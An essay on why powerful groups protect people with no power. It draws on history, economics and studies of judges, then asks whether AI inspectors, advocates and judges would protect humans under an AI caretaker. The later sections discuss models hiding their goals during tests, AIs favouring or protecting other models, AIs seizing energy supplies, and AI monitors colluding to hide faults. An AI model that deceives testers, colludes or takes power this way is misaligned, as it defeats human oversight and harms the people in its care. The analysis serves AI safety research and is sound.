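Before 1830 a married woman in England or the United States could not own property, keep her earnings or claim custody of her children. By 1900 she had most of these rights, though the legislators and nearly all the voters were men. Doepke and Tertilt (2009), in *Women's Liberation*, argue that each man wanted his own wife to have no rights and other men's wives to have some. He wanted his daughters, who would marry other men, to be able to stand up to their husbands. His children would also marry other women's children, and Doepke and Tertilt assume that mothers with more say at home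 get their children a better education. As education became more valuable, these gains began to outweigh the loss of power over his own wife.

The timing of the reforms fits the theory. Over the nineteenth century, the average number of children per American woman fell from almost seven to about 3.5, and primary schooling became nearly universal. Arguments in Parliament and the newspapers shifted from husbands' rights to children's needs. In 1837, for example, Thomas Talfourd told the House of Commons that keeping a mother from her child was cruel to both. A rival explanation, that wives gained rights because they went out to work, fits less well, since fewer than 5% of married American women had jobs in the late nineteenth century. But many other things changed in these decades, and women campaigned for the reforms, so the timing only modestly supports the theory.

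There is better evidence that daughters change how men in authority behave. In *Identifying Judicial Empathy*, Glynn and Sen (2015) studied 224 US appeals court judges and 990 cases about women's rights, mostly job discrimination. They compared judges with the same number of children, since parents cannot choose a child's sex. Judges with at least one daughter voted at least partly for the woman's side about 7 percentage points more often, a little under half the gap between Democratic and Republican appointees. Republicans accounted for most of the effect, and further daughters added nothing measurable, which suggests that judges learned something from the first one. The effect may not extend to politicians. Among male members of Congress from 2007 to 2017, having a daughter did not predict support for women's issues after controlling for party.

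A man's concern for his relatives leads him to protect their whole class only if he cannot protect them separately. Slaveholders often had children with women they owned, but a father who cared about such a child could free that child alone. Nicholas Darnall, for example, inherited land from his white father, who had owned his mother. The US Supreme Court confirmed Darnall's freedom in 1829. The law also gave children their mother's status, so having a slaveholder for a father did not make them free.

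People may also enforce a right because they expect to need it themselves. The American draft lottery of December 1969 assigned young men numbers at random, and those with low numbers were more likely to be sent to Vietnam. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker, in *Caught in the Draft* (2011), found that men with low numbers became more opposed to the war and more likely to vote Democratic than men with safe numbers. Their own risk of harm changed their politics, beyond any effect of knowing that others were suffering.

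This motive favours some wards over others. A voter of 60 may well end up in a nursing home, but she will never become a foster child, and she probably does not expect to go to prison.

### Shared interests and credible law

The American legal scholar Derrick Bell thought that white Americans supported Black people's rights only when it served their own interests. In *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma* (1980), he applied this idea to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools. Segregation was embarrassing the United States in its competition with the Soviet Union for allies in Asia and Africa, and the government told the Court so in a brief that quoted the secretary of state on the damage abroad. Black soldiers had also come home from the Second World War expecting better treatment, and some white people thought segregation was holding back the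 southern economy.

Bell's argument implies that protection will weaken when interests diverge, and he thought the courts' later retreat from desegregation showed this happening. The law professor Justin Driver has objected that "interests" is vague enough to fit almost any outcome. The objection is fair, since almost every reform suits some powerful person. The argument is more useful as a reason to ask whose interest supports a right and how long that interest will last. It also shows that pressure can come from outsiders. Black Americans had power of their own, as soldiers and workers, but a ward with no power could still benefit if a government wanted to impress foreigners.

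The English historian E. P. Thompson argued that law can make power look legitimate only if it sometimes goes against the powerful, because courts that always sided with landowners would not seem just. His book *Whigs and Hunters* (1975) is about the Black Act of 1723, which imposed the death penalty for dozens of offences, including some kinds of deer hunting. As a Marxist, Thompson expected to find the law serving the propertied class, and it mostly did. But in his view, because the rulers used law to justify their power, they became "prisoners of their own rhetoric", and poor people could sometimes use the law against them.

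Thompson's evidence is his reading of one statute and its period, and he did not measure how often the poor won. His explanation also works only if the rulers care whether the people being protected believe in the law. Landowners cared somewhat about farm labourers' opinions because they could not station soldiers in every village, but an infant has no opinion of the courts for rulers to worry about. If a court wants to look fair to other members of the ruling class, it may protect a few wards whose cases attract attention and neglect the rest.

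### How citizens restrain a ruler

Rulers usually need somebody's support, which gives their supporters a way to stop them. In Barry Weingast's model in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens and can violate the rights of either. Each group then decides whether to resist, at some loss to itself, without knowing what the other will do. The ruler falls if both resist, but a group that resists alone suffers both that loss and the violation.

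A ruler can therefore abuse one group as long as the other stays quiet, and he may share the proceeds with the other to keep it quiet. He has a reason to respect both groups only if each expects the other to react when he harms either. This is hard to arrange because the groups have different interests and may disagree about what counts as a violation. A constitution helps by marking limits that everyone can see. In England, for example, the Tories had tolerated royal attacks on their rivals, the Whigs, until King James II turned on the Tories too. In 1688 the two parties joined to remove him, and the next year Parliament listed things no king may do.

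*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) extends this reasoning to law in general. Much punishment, such as refusing to trade with a cheat, depends on people who will take part only if others do. They need a public, shared way of deciding who has done wrong, and the law can provide one. But they will take part only if the law also deals with their own grievances reasonably well.

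This account persuasively explains why law serves its enforcers, but it gives them no reason to include people whose help they do not need. Wards benefit only if the rules cover them for some other reason. Once the rules do, coordination can help wards even if they have no power. Dragu and Polborn (2013) point out that a government usually needs officials to carry out its abuses. A guard ordered to beat prisoners may be more willing to refuse if he thinks his colleagues will refuse too, and well-known human rights laws can give him a reason to think so.

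### When self-interest protects a third group

Adding a powerless group to Weingast's model shows how far self-interest can protect that group. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration and are not his.

Suppose a ruler abuses a group that can do nothing about it. Two strong groups can stop him if both resist, but each loses 1 by resisting. The abuse doesn't harm them directly, but if they tolerate it, he may be more willing to turn on them later. A strong group loses 3 if he violates its rights. If tolerating the abuse raises the probability of that by *p*, it raises the group's expected loss by 3 × *p*. Resisting is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is more than one third.

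A strong group should resist if *p* is 0.5, because its expected loss is 1.5, but not if *p* is 0.1, because the loss is then only 0.3. However, a group that expects the other to do nothing will also do nothing, however large *p* is. Resistance is also less likely if joint resistance works only half the time, because *p* must then be more than two thirds to justify it.

A clear line between the classes lowers *p*. If a ruler jails people for criticising him, anyone with opinions may be next, but if he abuses only people of one colour or legal status, everyone else can see that they are safe. The laws of the slave states drew such a line and assured white citizens that they were on the safe side of it. Public, precise rules help strong groups defend each other, but they can also make it safer for those groups to abandon everyone else. Such lines have been normal. Wallis and North (2013) observe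 that relatively few societies, over the last three centuries, have managed to apply rules that treat everyone the same on a wide scale.

Members of a dominant class sometimes took more interest in the rights of the powerless when denying those rights also affected, or seemed to affect, people like themselves. In the 1840s German immigrants in New Orleans rallied behind Sally Miller, an enslaved woman who they believed was a lost child from one of their own families, and Louisiana's highest court freed her. From 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. Many white northerners who had shown little concern for slaves objected because the rule restricted their own right to petition.

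Concern for the third group gives a strong group more reason to resist. Suppose the strong group cares enough about these people to value their safety at 0.8. If *p* is 0.1, its total stake is 0.3 plus 0.8, or 1.1, and it should resist. Moderate concern can therefore be enough when the group also has some self-interest in resisting. If *p* is zero, concern alone must outweigh what the group would lose by resisting.

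### Are enforcers impartial?

Judges are supposed to apply the law without any of these calculations. Experiments and court records give some idea of how far people manage this when the victim belongs to another group.

For *Parochial Altruism in Humans* (2006), Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr ran an experiment with members of two small communities in Papua New Guinea. One player received 10 kina, the local currency, and could share it with a second player who had nothing. A third player had 5 kina and could spend up to 2 to punish the first, who lost 3 kina for each kina spent. The researchers varied which community each player came from.

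The third players punished selfishness much more when the victim came from their own community, whether or not the offender did. First players expected leniency from third players of their own community, and gave less when the third player was one of them. The version closest to a dominant class is the one in which the offender and the third player shared a community and the victim was an outsider. Outsiders got some protection, but less than members of the third player's community.

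Judges can favor members of their own ethnic group, even though their training, their duty to give reasons and the prospect of appeal might reduce this bias. In *Judicial Ingroup Bias in the Shadow of Terrorism* (2011), Moses Shayo and Asaf Zussman studied Israeli small claims cases from 2000 to 2004, when cases went to Arab or Jewish judges effectively at random. A claim was 17 to 20 percentage points more likely to succeed if the judge and the claimant belonged to the same ethnic group. The bias was much stronger in courts near places where terrorist attacks had killed people in the previous year.

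*In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, a far larger study by Elliott Ash and colleagues, examined more than 5 million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018, again relying on the near-random assignment of judges. On average, defendants did no better before a judge who shared their sex, religion or last name. The estimates were precise enough to rule out effects even a fifth as large as those in most earlier studies. Some bias did appear when identity was more prominent. Judges slightly favoured defendants of their own religion during Ramadan, and they favoured defendants who shared a rare last name with them.

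The Indian result deserves more weight as a guide to ordinary cases because the study is large, and because small studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. The Israeli result is a better guide to courts in the middle of a violent conflict. Together they suggest that judges can treat outsiders much like their own people in routine cases, but do so less reliably when the groups are fighting. That is roughly what happened in Missouri, where the high court gave up its free-soil rule as the quarrel over slavery grew worse.

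Neither study can detect a prejudice that all the judges share. If Hindu and Muslim judges were equally harsh on Muslim defendants, the method would show no in-group bias. This limitation is serious for wards because no judge is an infant or has severe dementia, so there is no second group of judges to compare with the first. Glynn and Sen cite work showing that female judges vote differently from male judges in sex discrimination cases but not in others, and that Black judges are more likely to rule liberally in cases about race. This suggests that judges who lack a group's experience may miss something, and in cases about wards, all judges may miss the same thing.

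### Motives that do not depend on the ward's power

The table sorts the motives by whether the ward needs some power of their own.

| Motive | What it needs | Must the ward have power? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of revolt | The powerless can threaten the rulers at least sometimes | Yes |
| Credible law | Rulers care whether the powerless accept the law | Usually |
| Rivalry within the elite | Part of the elite gains from new voters or from exposing abuse | Only if the ward is to be a voter |
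| Converging interests | Something the dominant class wants also helps the ward | Not always |
| Family ties | Enforcers have relatives among the wards and cannot protect them separately | No |
| Prospect of becoming a ward | Enforcers face a real chance of it | No |
| Restraining a common ruler | Tolerating abuse makes the enforcers much less safe | No |
| Moral conviction | Enough people will pay the cost, and can influence the government | No |

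Family ties, the prospect of becoming a ward and the need to restrain a common ruler all depend on some connection between the enforcers' lives and the wards'. A sharp enough division between the classes removes all three. An enforcer's interests may still happen to coincide with a ward's, but they cannot be relied on to stay that way, so the remaining reason to enforce the ward's rights is conviction.

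Conviction clearly matters when the dominant class has little to lose by acting on it. Acemoglu and Robinson explain most extensions of the vote by fear of revolution, but they attribute British women's suffrage mostly to changed attitudes. They see no serious threat of revolution in the suffragettes' campaign, and they note that giving women the vote did little to move money from rich to poor.

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the best evidence that people can also act on conviction when it requires great sacrifice. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that from 1807 to 1867 the campaign cost the country about 1.8% of its national income a year, including losses to its sugar trade. About 5,000 British people died in the effort. It is hard to find a selfish motive strong enough to explain this. Seymour Drescher's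 *Econocide* (1977) made a strong case that Britain's slave colonies were thriving when Parliament banned the trade, although some historians have argued that slavery was becoming unprofitable.

Kaufmann and Pape describe the British campaign's core supporters as Protestants who thought slavery was a national sin and wanted to purify their own country. They do not conclude that the British loved humanity more than other people did. The supporters were a minority, but the main parties were often closely matched in Parliament and needed their votes. This rivalry within the elite gave them far more influence than their numbers would suggest. Had one party been secure in power, they might have achieved much less with the same convictions.

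Even this campaign was generous to the owners. The act of 1833 paid them £20 million in compensation and the slaves nothing. It also made most of the people it freed work for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. In 1846 Parliament began to lower the duties that had kept slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil out of the British market. British shoppers then bought more of the sugar that made the slave trade profitable, while the navy was still chasing slave ships.

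## Whether AI enforcers would protect humans against an AI guardian

The enslaved people whom Parliament freed in 1833 had some power, since they could rebel and their owners needed their work. Humans under an AI caretaker might have neither advantage. Suppose AI systems grow the food, run the hospitals and command any remaining police and armies. Humans have no votes that count, own nothing the AIs want, do no work that an AI couldn't do more cheaply, and would lose any fight. On paper they still have rights, such as the right to medical treatment. If the caretaker stops treating a woman's kidney disease to save electricity, only an AI inspector can notice, only an AI advocate can bring her claim, and only an AI judge can order the caretaker to resume treatment.

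All of these enforcers could help her, but it is unclear why they would. Nobody has observed such a situation, because in 2026 people still own the computers that AI systems run on and can retrain the systems or switch them off. The evidence therefore comes from history, theory and tests on AI systems in a very different position.

### How people could lose their leverage

Humans could end up powerless even if no AI seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on them. A government funded by taxes has a reason to educate its workers. It also needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to attack the population they come from. If AI systems can do all these jobs better or more cheaply, companies and governments will replace people for fear of losing to competitors that do.

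Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they need little from them. Elections might continue while the real decisions were made elsewhere. The law might become so complex that a woman who wanted to challenge her caretaker would need an AI just to learn her rights. Using one institution to correct another might also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

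Institutions sometimes serve people they do not need. Governments pay for the care of people with severe dementia, who will never work again. But they often have relatives who vote, and many other voters expect to grow old. If AIs made the decisions, humans would have no such allies. More basically, AI may never be able to replace people so completely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption has held so far.

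### Would AIs keep the law that protects people?

The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful. In *Prefer law to values* (2009), he asks readers to imagine choosing a country to retire to. They might not care much whether the locals valued their skills, but they would want low prices and safety from theft and violence. Hanson thinks people should judge a future with vastly more capable robots the same way. The robots would need to respect human property, but they would not need to share human values. If they kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with people, humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income".

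Hanson argues that AIs that trade with one another will have disputes, and that settling them by law usually takes fewer resources than fighting. His argument doesn't assume that AIs are kind, but it shows only that they would need some law, and that law might not cover humans.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives a reason AI enforcers might protect humans. He argues that AIs would keep the existing system if they would lose more than they gained by switching to another. If AIs took people's property, other AIs might conclude that theirs was not safe either. In a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he describes a world in which AIs do essentially all the work and people live off land or companies they own. Assadi recognises that AIs could choose a different rule, such as property rights only for AIs.

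*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs could maintain the rule of law among themselves without extending it to humans. Human law protects other animals only as far as people's values and tastes require. People did not respect the property rights of dodos, or even those of humans from other cultures. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes how a group can lose the law's protection. People who break the law can expect the majority that enforces it to punish them, unless they can organise a new group powerful enough to replace that majority. Politicians who made it legal to steal from Lebanese people would be trying to organise such a group.

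The comparison with dodos is weak, because dodos never owned anything under human law, whereas people would start out as owners under the law that AIs inherited. The slave states are a closer precedent. White citizens there did not conclude from slavery that their own farms were at risk, and a rule that only AIs have rights would draw an equally clear line between those with rights and those without. Hanson's argument is stronger if AIs cannot easily draw that line, for instance because people and AIs jointly own companies whose assets are hard to divide.

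Even a law that protected everyone's property would do little for the woman with kidney disease if she owned nothing. She needs a law that requires someone to treat her, and AIs have no obvious need for such a law among themselves.

### A bargain that depends on trade

People might do better to make a deal with AIs while people still have something to offer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. Their proposal concerns AIs that can do most valuable work as well as people but have goals people don't share. Under present law, a company may switch off such an AI at any time, which gives both the AI and humans a reason to strike first.

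In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do.

Enforceable contracts give humans and AIs an alternative to attacking each other. An AI could develop a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court would make both sides keep the agreement. In the model, each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

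This calculation assumes that both sides are very patient. Salib and Goldstein write that if the parties valued later gains less, they would generally need more exchanges. With these numbers, adding exchanges works only if the parties discount each exchange by less than 0.06% relative to the one before. At 0.06%, an endless series of exchanges is worth 5,000 today, the same as a successful attack, and at 0.1% it is worth only 3,000. The figures are illustrative, so this does not refute the proposal, but trade alone may not be enough to keep the peace.

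The model also assumes that an attack ends all trade between the two sides. But slaveholders profited from people's work by force rather than trade, and an AI that valued human labour might do the same.

People might have something to sell even if AIs were better at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would lose her $500 of paid work, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. An AI might likewise pay people to maintain its computers so that it could save its scarce chips for more valuable work. Economists call this comparative advantage. But this reason to trade disappears if people use up whatever the AI is short of. People need energy to live, though not advanced chips, so an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve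 in the dark".

Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose would not make people safer once people had nothing to offer, so the bargain cannot help the woman with kidney disease. It is meant for an earlier period, when people can still trade and AIs would still lose something by attacking them. The proposal might lengthen that period by giving AIs a reason to keep the peace, or shorten it by letting them accumulate wealth. To reduce the risk of shortening it, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve or copy themselves freely. They warn that an AI able to coordinate easily with many copies of itself might lose its reason to cooperate with people.

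### A thousand soldiers or a thousand copies

Rulers need helpers to carry out their abuses, so enough refusals can stop them. Anthropic wants its AI system, Claude, to refuse in such cases. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, quotes a passage from it that compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

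Many copies of Claude can run at once, but unlike soldiers in an army, copies of the same model tend to make the same choice. Suppose an order requires a thousand soldiers, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. About 50 will refuse, and at least one almost certainly will. In the extreme case where a thousand copies of a model with the same 5% chance always decide alike, there is a 95% chance that all of them will obey, the same as for a single copy. Three unrelated models, each with a 5% chance of refusing, would do only slightly better, with a 14% chance that at least one refused.

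Copies also have an advantage over human soldiers. A soldier may obey an order he hates because he fears being the only one to refuse, but a copy that refuses can expect the others to do the same. If training has made refusal reliable, a thousand copies would be a better safeguard than a thousand conscripts. If it hasn't, the person in charge can try different wordings until one works, then use it on every copy.

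Refusal also does little for someone neglected by their caretaker. A woman can go without treatment without anyone carrying out an order. She needs an inspector to look for her and an advocate to take up her case, and they may fail her without doing anything they would think to refuse.

### Do AI systems favour one another?

AI enforcers might protect a human less well if they favoured other AIs over people, and some experiments suggest that AI systems do favour text written by AI. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2024) asked language models, which are AI systems that produce text, to choose between a person's description of an item and a language model's description of the same item. The items were consumer products, research papers and films. All five models tested chose the model-written product descriptions more often than human judges did. When GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had written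 the description, the models chose it 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose it only 36% of the time. The paper warned that AI systems might come to discriminate implicitly against humans in general.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to test whether each model favoured its own writing beyond its general tastes. Across all three kinds of item, models favoured their own text by about 2 percentage points more than those tastes would predict, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points, but it could have missed one of 3 points or less. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, models seemed to favour their own text by about 15 points, but they were answering questions, so a model may have chosen its own text because it agreed with what the text said.

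A model's preference for AI writing does not show that it would side with AIs against humans. In the experiments, models chose between two descriptions of the same product, and neither choice harmed anyone. If an AI judge did favor AI writing, a person could have another AI write their complaint. The experiments also used early models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer ones may behave differently.

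A bias shared by every AI judge could still be a bigger problem for human wards than each model's preference for its own writing. If each model favoured only its own text, a person could ask for a different judge, but that wouldn't help if every judge had the same bias. Laurito and colleagues could measure the shared bias only because they had human judges for comparison, and there would be none if every judge were an AI.

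According to Fortune (2026), University of California researchers found that AI models sometimes act to protect other models. They suggested the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents or something like solidarity among AIs.

### How far trained values carry over

Training might give AI systems values strong enough to outweigh any such bias. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Training on examples similar to the test improved results on that test but not in separate audits. Learning to reason about other people's dilemmas apparently affected the models more broadly than practising the right responses did.

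In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to give a model the values its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow settings.

The two findings are compatible, since some methods may work better than others. But an AI judge in a world where humans had no power would be in a situation very different from anything in today's training. A model that learned to treat people fairly while working for them would have to keep doing so when it no longer had to answer to them.

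No test on present models can show whether AI enforcers would protect humans against an AI guardian. The people running a test can retrain or delete the model, and a model may behave well for that reason. Salib and Goldstein cite research suggesting that models may hide their goals during safety tests and appear well-behaved only while they think someone is testing them. Even a sincere model might behave differently once it had power, as people sometimes do. The enforcers would also be later systems, perhaps trained by other AIs.

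Tests are therefore better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. Researchers could give a model two versions of a dispute that differ only in whether the accused guardian is an AI or a human. It would be a clear warning if the model were more lenient towards the AI, but only mildly reassuring if it treated both alike.

### Which human motives could AIs have?

The reasons that have led dominant classes to protect the people below them would mostly be weaker for AIs. AIs would not fear a revolt, because humans under an AI guardian could not threaten anyone. The guardian also would not need those humans to see its law as legitimate. It might want weaker AIs to respect its courts, but those AIs would probably judge the courts by how AIs fared there.

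The interests of AIs and people might coincide for a time. For example, AIs might keep people healthy to study them. But research subjects can be healthy without being free, and the AIs might eventually learn all they wanted to know.

Rivalry among AIs could be more useful. If two groups of AIs were competing for influence, one might expose the other's neglect of the humans in its care. This would work only if some of the AIs they wanted to win over cared about people. If the two groups were evenly matched, these AIs could be a minority, as the British opponents of the slave trade were. A single system that controlled everything would not need their support.

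Family feeling has a loose counterpart in AI systems. They learn from human writing, so they may acquire some human sympathies, and an AI that had looked after the same man for 40 years might become attached to him. But it could protect him without helping anybody else, just as a slaveholder could free his own child and keep the other slaves.

AIs might also restrain a caretaker to protect themselves. If the caretaker lied to inspectors about the woman's treatment, other AIs would have reason to wonder what else it lied about. An openly announced rule that humans come last would worry them less, because they could see that it did not apply to them. Self-protection therefore gives AIs a stronger reason to restrain a caretaker that cheats than one that changes the law to exclude people.

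A strong AI may well become a weak one, even though no AI will become a human child or develop dementia. Newer systems could overtake it within a few years and then control the computers it runs on. So it might want a firm rule that the strong may not dispossess the weak, and it might protect people because their treatment would be the first test of that rule.

The best self-interested reason for AIs to protect humans is that newer AIs may one day treat them as they treated humans, but this depends on several assumptions. The AI must care what happens to it after newer systems overtake it, and some AIs may not mind being replaced by a successor with the same goals. It must also have no easier way to protect itself, such as improving itself or holding back its rivals. And newer AIs must regard the treatment of humans as a precedent for the treatment of old AIs. Otherwise, an AI that expects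 to become obsolete could support strong rights for obsolete AIs and none for people.

Moral conviction doesn't depend on any of this. It is also the motive people can now influence most, because they still train the systems. It may not have to be very strong, because although Britain's campaign against the slave trade was expensive, AIs in an economy as rich as Hanson imagines could keep every human in comfort for a tiny share of what they produced.

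Competition could make it hard for AIs to keep providing even a small share for people. An AI that used energy on people might be outcompeted by one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of companies and states that keep human workers. AIs that cared about people would therefore have to make the others contribute too. They would also have to pass their concern on to the systems that replaced them, and the people they protected would have no way to check whether they had.

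## Designing AI advocates for humans

An AI advocate is an AI system that would press humans' claims against an AI caretaker. Nobody has built one, since there is no AI caretaker yet. But several writers have proposed AI systems that would represent or protect people in other settings, and we can use their ideas to help work out what an advocate for the woman with kidney disease would need.

### Delegates, fiduciaries and rivals

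Kulveit and colleagues, who warned that people could gradually lose their leverage, also recommended giving them AI delegates to argue for their interests. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) explains how such a delegate could work for someone else. A "platform agent" serves the company that runs it, so when booking a customer's hotel, it may favour one that pays the company. An "agent advocate" serves only its user and could run on the user's own computer. To make agent advocates possible, Kapoor and colleagues want public access to computing power and to capable models that the big platforms do not own. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) likewise proposes a personal agent that the user owns and controls.

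Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes a personal AI advocate that bargains all day on its owner's behalf. If a child has asthma, for example, her family's advocate could set a high price for letting diesel trucks onto their street. A delivery company's advocate would then decide whether to pay or take another route.

Other proposals borrow from the law on fiduciaries, people such as lawyers and trustees who must act in someone else's interests. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is about AI systems operated by people or companies that already owe fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. The operator remains the fiduciary, and the system must uphold those duties. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, wants to hold chatbots to a similar standard because people discuss their mental health and money with them, as they would with a doctor or a financial adviser.

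*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) focuses more on what an AI will refuse to do than on whom it serves. It contrasts law-following AIs with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever that helps the person they work for and they expect to get away with it. Under the proposal, AI agents would have legal duties without necessarily having rights. Anyone who wanted to use an AI agent for high-stakes work, especially in government, would first have to show that it follows the law.

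Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can get reliable help from AI systems they do not trust by making the systems compete. Some would propose plans and others would look for faults in them. People would choose a plan, and other systems would monitor the work. Drexler thinks it would be hard for the systems to collude to hide a fault if there were many of them, with different histories and opposing goals, and if a single honest report were enough to expose the deception.

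All these proposals were meant for a world where humans still hold power. Krier's agents bargain with their owners' money and votes, and a fiduciary duty has little effect unless a court will enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on laws that elected representatives passed. If AIs made the laws, they could repeal the woman's right to treatment, and a caretaker that followed the law perfectly could then let her die.

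Drexler's argument would hold up best if humans lost power, since AIs could look for one another's faults without people. But he leaves the choice of plan to people, and his conditions fit a panel of question-answering systems better than they fit a court. He lists repeated dealings and shared knowledge of the situation among the things that make collusion easier. An advocate would deal with the same caretaker for years, and each would know how the other had behaved.

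### Choices in the design

If people set up an advocate for the woman with kidney disease while they still could, they would have to decide who should build and train it. The caretaker's developer would have a reason to make it undemanding. Alaska's court visitors face that conflict of interest when they review the work of the office that pays them. A separate developer would remove the conflict, though it might still train the advocate on much the same data as the caretaker.

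The advocate also needs computing power, and whoever supplies it can weaken the advocate without breaking any rule, as late federal payments weakened the disability agency in New Jersey. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, expects personal representatives to lose to corporate ones largely because they will have less computing power. A company can already hire better lawyers than the person suing it, but both sides think with human brains, so the individual has some chance of outwitting the company. A cheap model would have much less chance against one that used far more computing power.

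Krier hopes that people's agents would make up for this by joining forces. He imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly to demand compensation from a polluting factory. Kulveit thinks a company's AIs would still coordinate better, because they share one goal while each personal agent serves a different person. How well personal agents coordinate may depend on the dispute. Kidney patients would all want the caretaker to keep the dialysis machines running, but if there were too few machines, their advocates would compete for them. Advocates could also have a right to as much computing power as the caretaker uses on the same case, if somebody independent could measure that use.

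Somebody must be able to replace an advocate that does badly. A judge who alone holds that power may remove an advocate for complaining too much, as India's Supreme Court removed Sheela Barse. The person the advocate represents has a better claim to choose, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent learns so much about its user over the years that it becomes hard to leave. Switching would be easier if the user kept the record of what the agent had learned and could give it to the next one.

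The power to inspect matters at least as much. An advocate that saw only the records the caretaker gave it would be like the Red Cross delegate at Theresienstadt, who followed the route the SS had prepared. The advocate should be able to examine the dialysis machines, compare their power use with the treatment records, and talk to the woman without the caretaker listening. It should also have its own sensors, in case the caretaker falsifies readings from the other sensors.

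If the caretaker plans to stop a patient's treatment, an advocate that can only object may be too late. An American nursing home generally has to keep a resident while she appeals her eviction, and a similar rule could oblige the caretaker to continue treatment until a judge had heard the case. A general power to halt the caretaker's actions would be more dangerous, because an advocate might mistakenly stop an urgent operation. It would be safer to let the advocate keep existing care in place, and to require a judge to decide quickly on anything else.

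The advocate must also learn what she wants. Krier expects an agent to do this through many conversations and to update its understanding as she changes, though he accepts that this understanding will never be perfect. An advocate that understands her well may stop asking her. It might predict that she would agree to end her treatment and treat the prediction as her consent. Oregon's court visitors must write down what the person actually expressed, and the same rule would be sensible for AI advocates. An infant has expressed nothing, so its advocate would need a default like that of American nursing home ombudsmen, who assume that a resident wants her health, safety, welfare and rights protected.

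Finally, she has to judge the advocate's work even though she cannot follow its reasoning. New Mexico's courts failed to question suspicious reports from people managing other adults' property, but the judges could have understood those reports if they had looked. An AI advocate should therefore report facts she can check herself, such as how many hours of dialysis the caretaker promised and how many she received.

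She could also ask the same question in two opposite ways. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this method to find errors without knowing the right answers. If a model accepts both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, it must be wrong about one of them. But the method misses errors that a model makes consistently. A model trained to give consistent answers would rarely contradict itself, so the method would miss nearly all its remaining errors.

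### Why many advocates may fail together

Giving the woman several advocates, any one of which could go to court, might make her safer, but how much safer depends on whether their failures are independent. Suppose she has five advocates, and each has a 10% chance of failing to notice that the caretaker has cut her treatment. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

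Engineers know that backup systems often fail for a shared reason. Two pressure sensors in a factory may both miss a dangerous rise in pressure because the same technician set them wrongly. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain the most widely used way of allowing for this, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits each component's failures into independent ones and ones with a common cause. The common-cause share is called β. If each of *n* components fails with probability *p*, a simple version of the formula is:

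P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

The first part is the chance of a common-cause failure, which in this model defeats every component. The second is the chance that they all fail separately. If β is 0.1, the chance that all five advocates fail is just over 0.01, about a thousand times what it would be if they failed independently. Two advocates would fail together about 1.8% of the time and three about 1.1%, so the fourth and fifth add very little protection. Even a hundred advocates would leave a risk of 1%. To reduce it further, designers would have to make each advocate more reliable or reduce the causes of failure they share.

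One international standard puts β between 1% and 10% for sensors. Using the same design, software, staff or procedures for every component tends to raise β. AI models from different companies may share much of their training data and methods, and experiments suggest they also make many of the same errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

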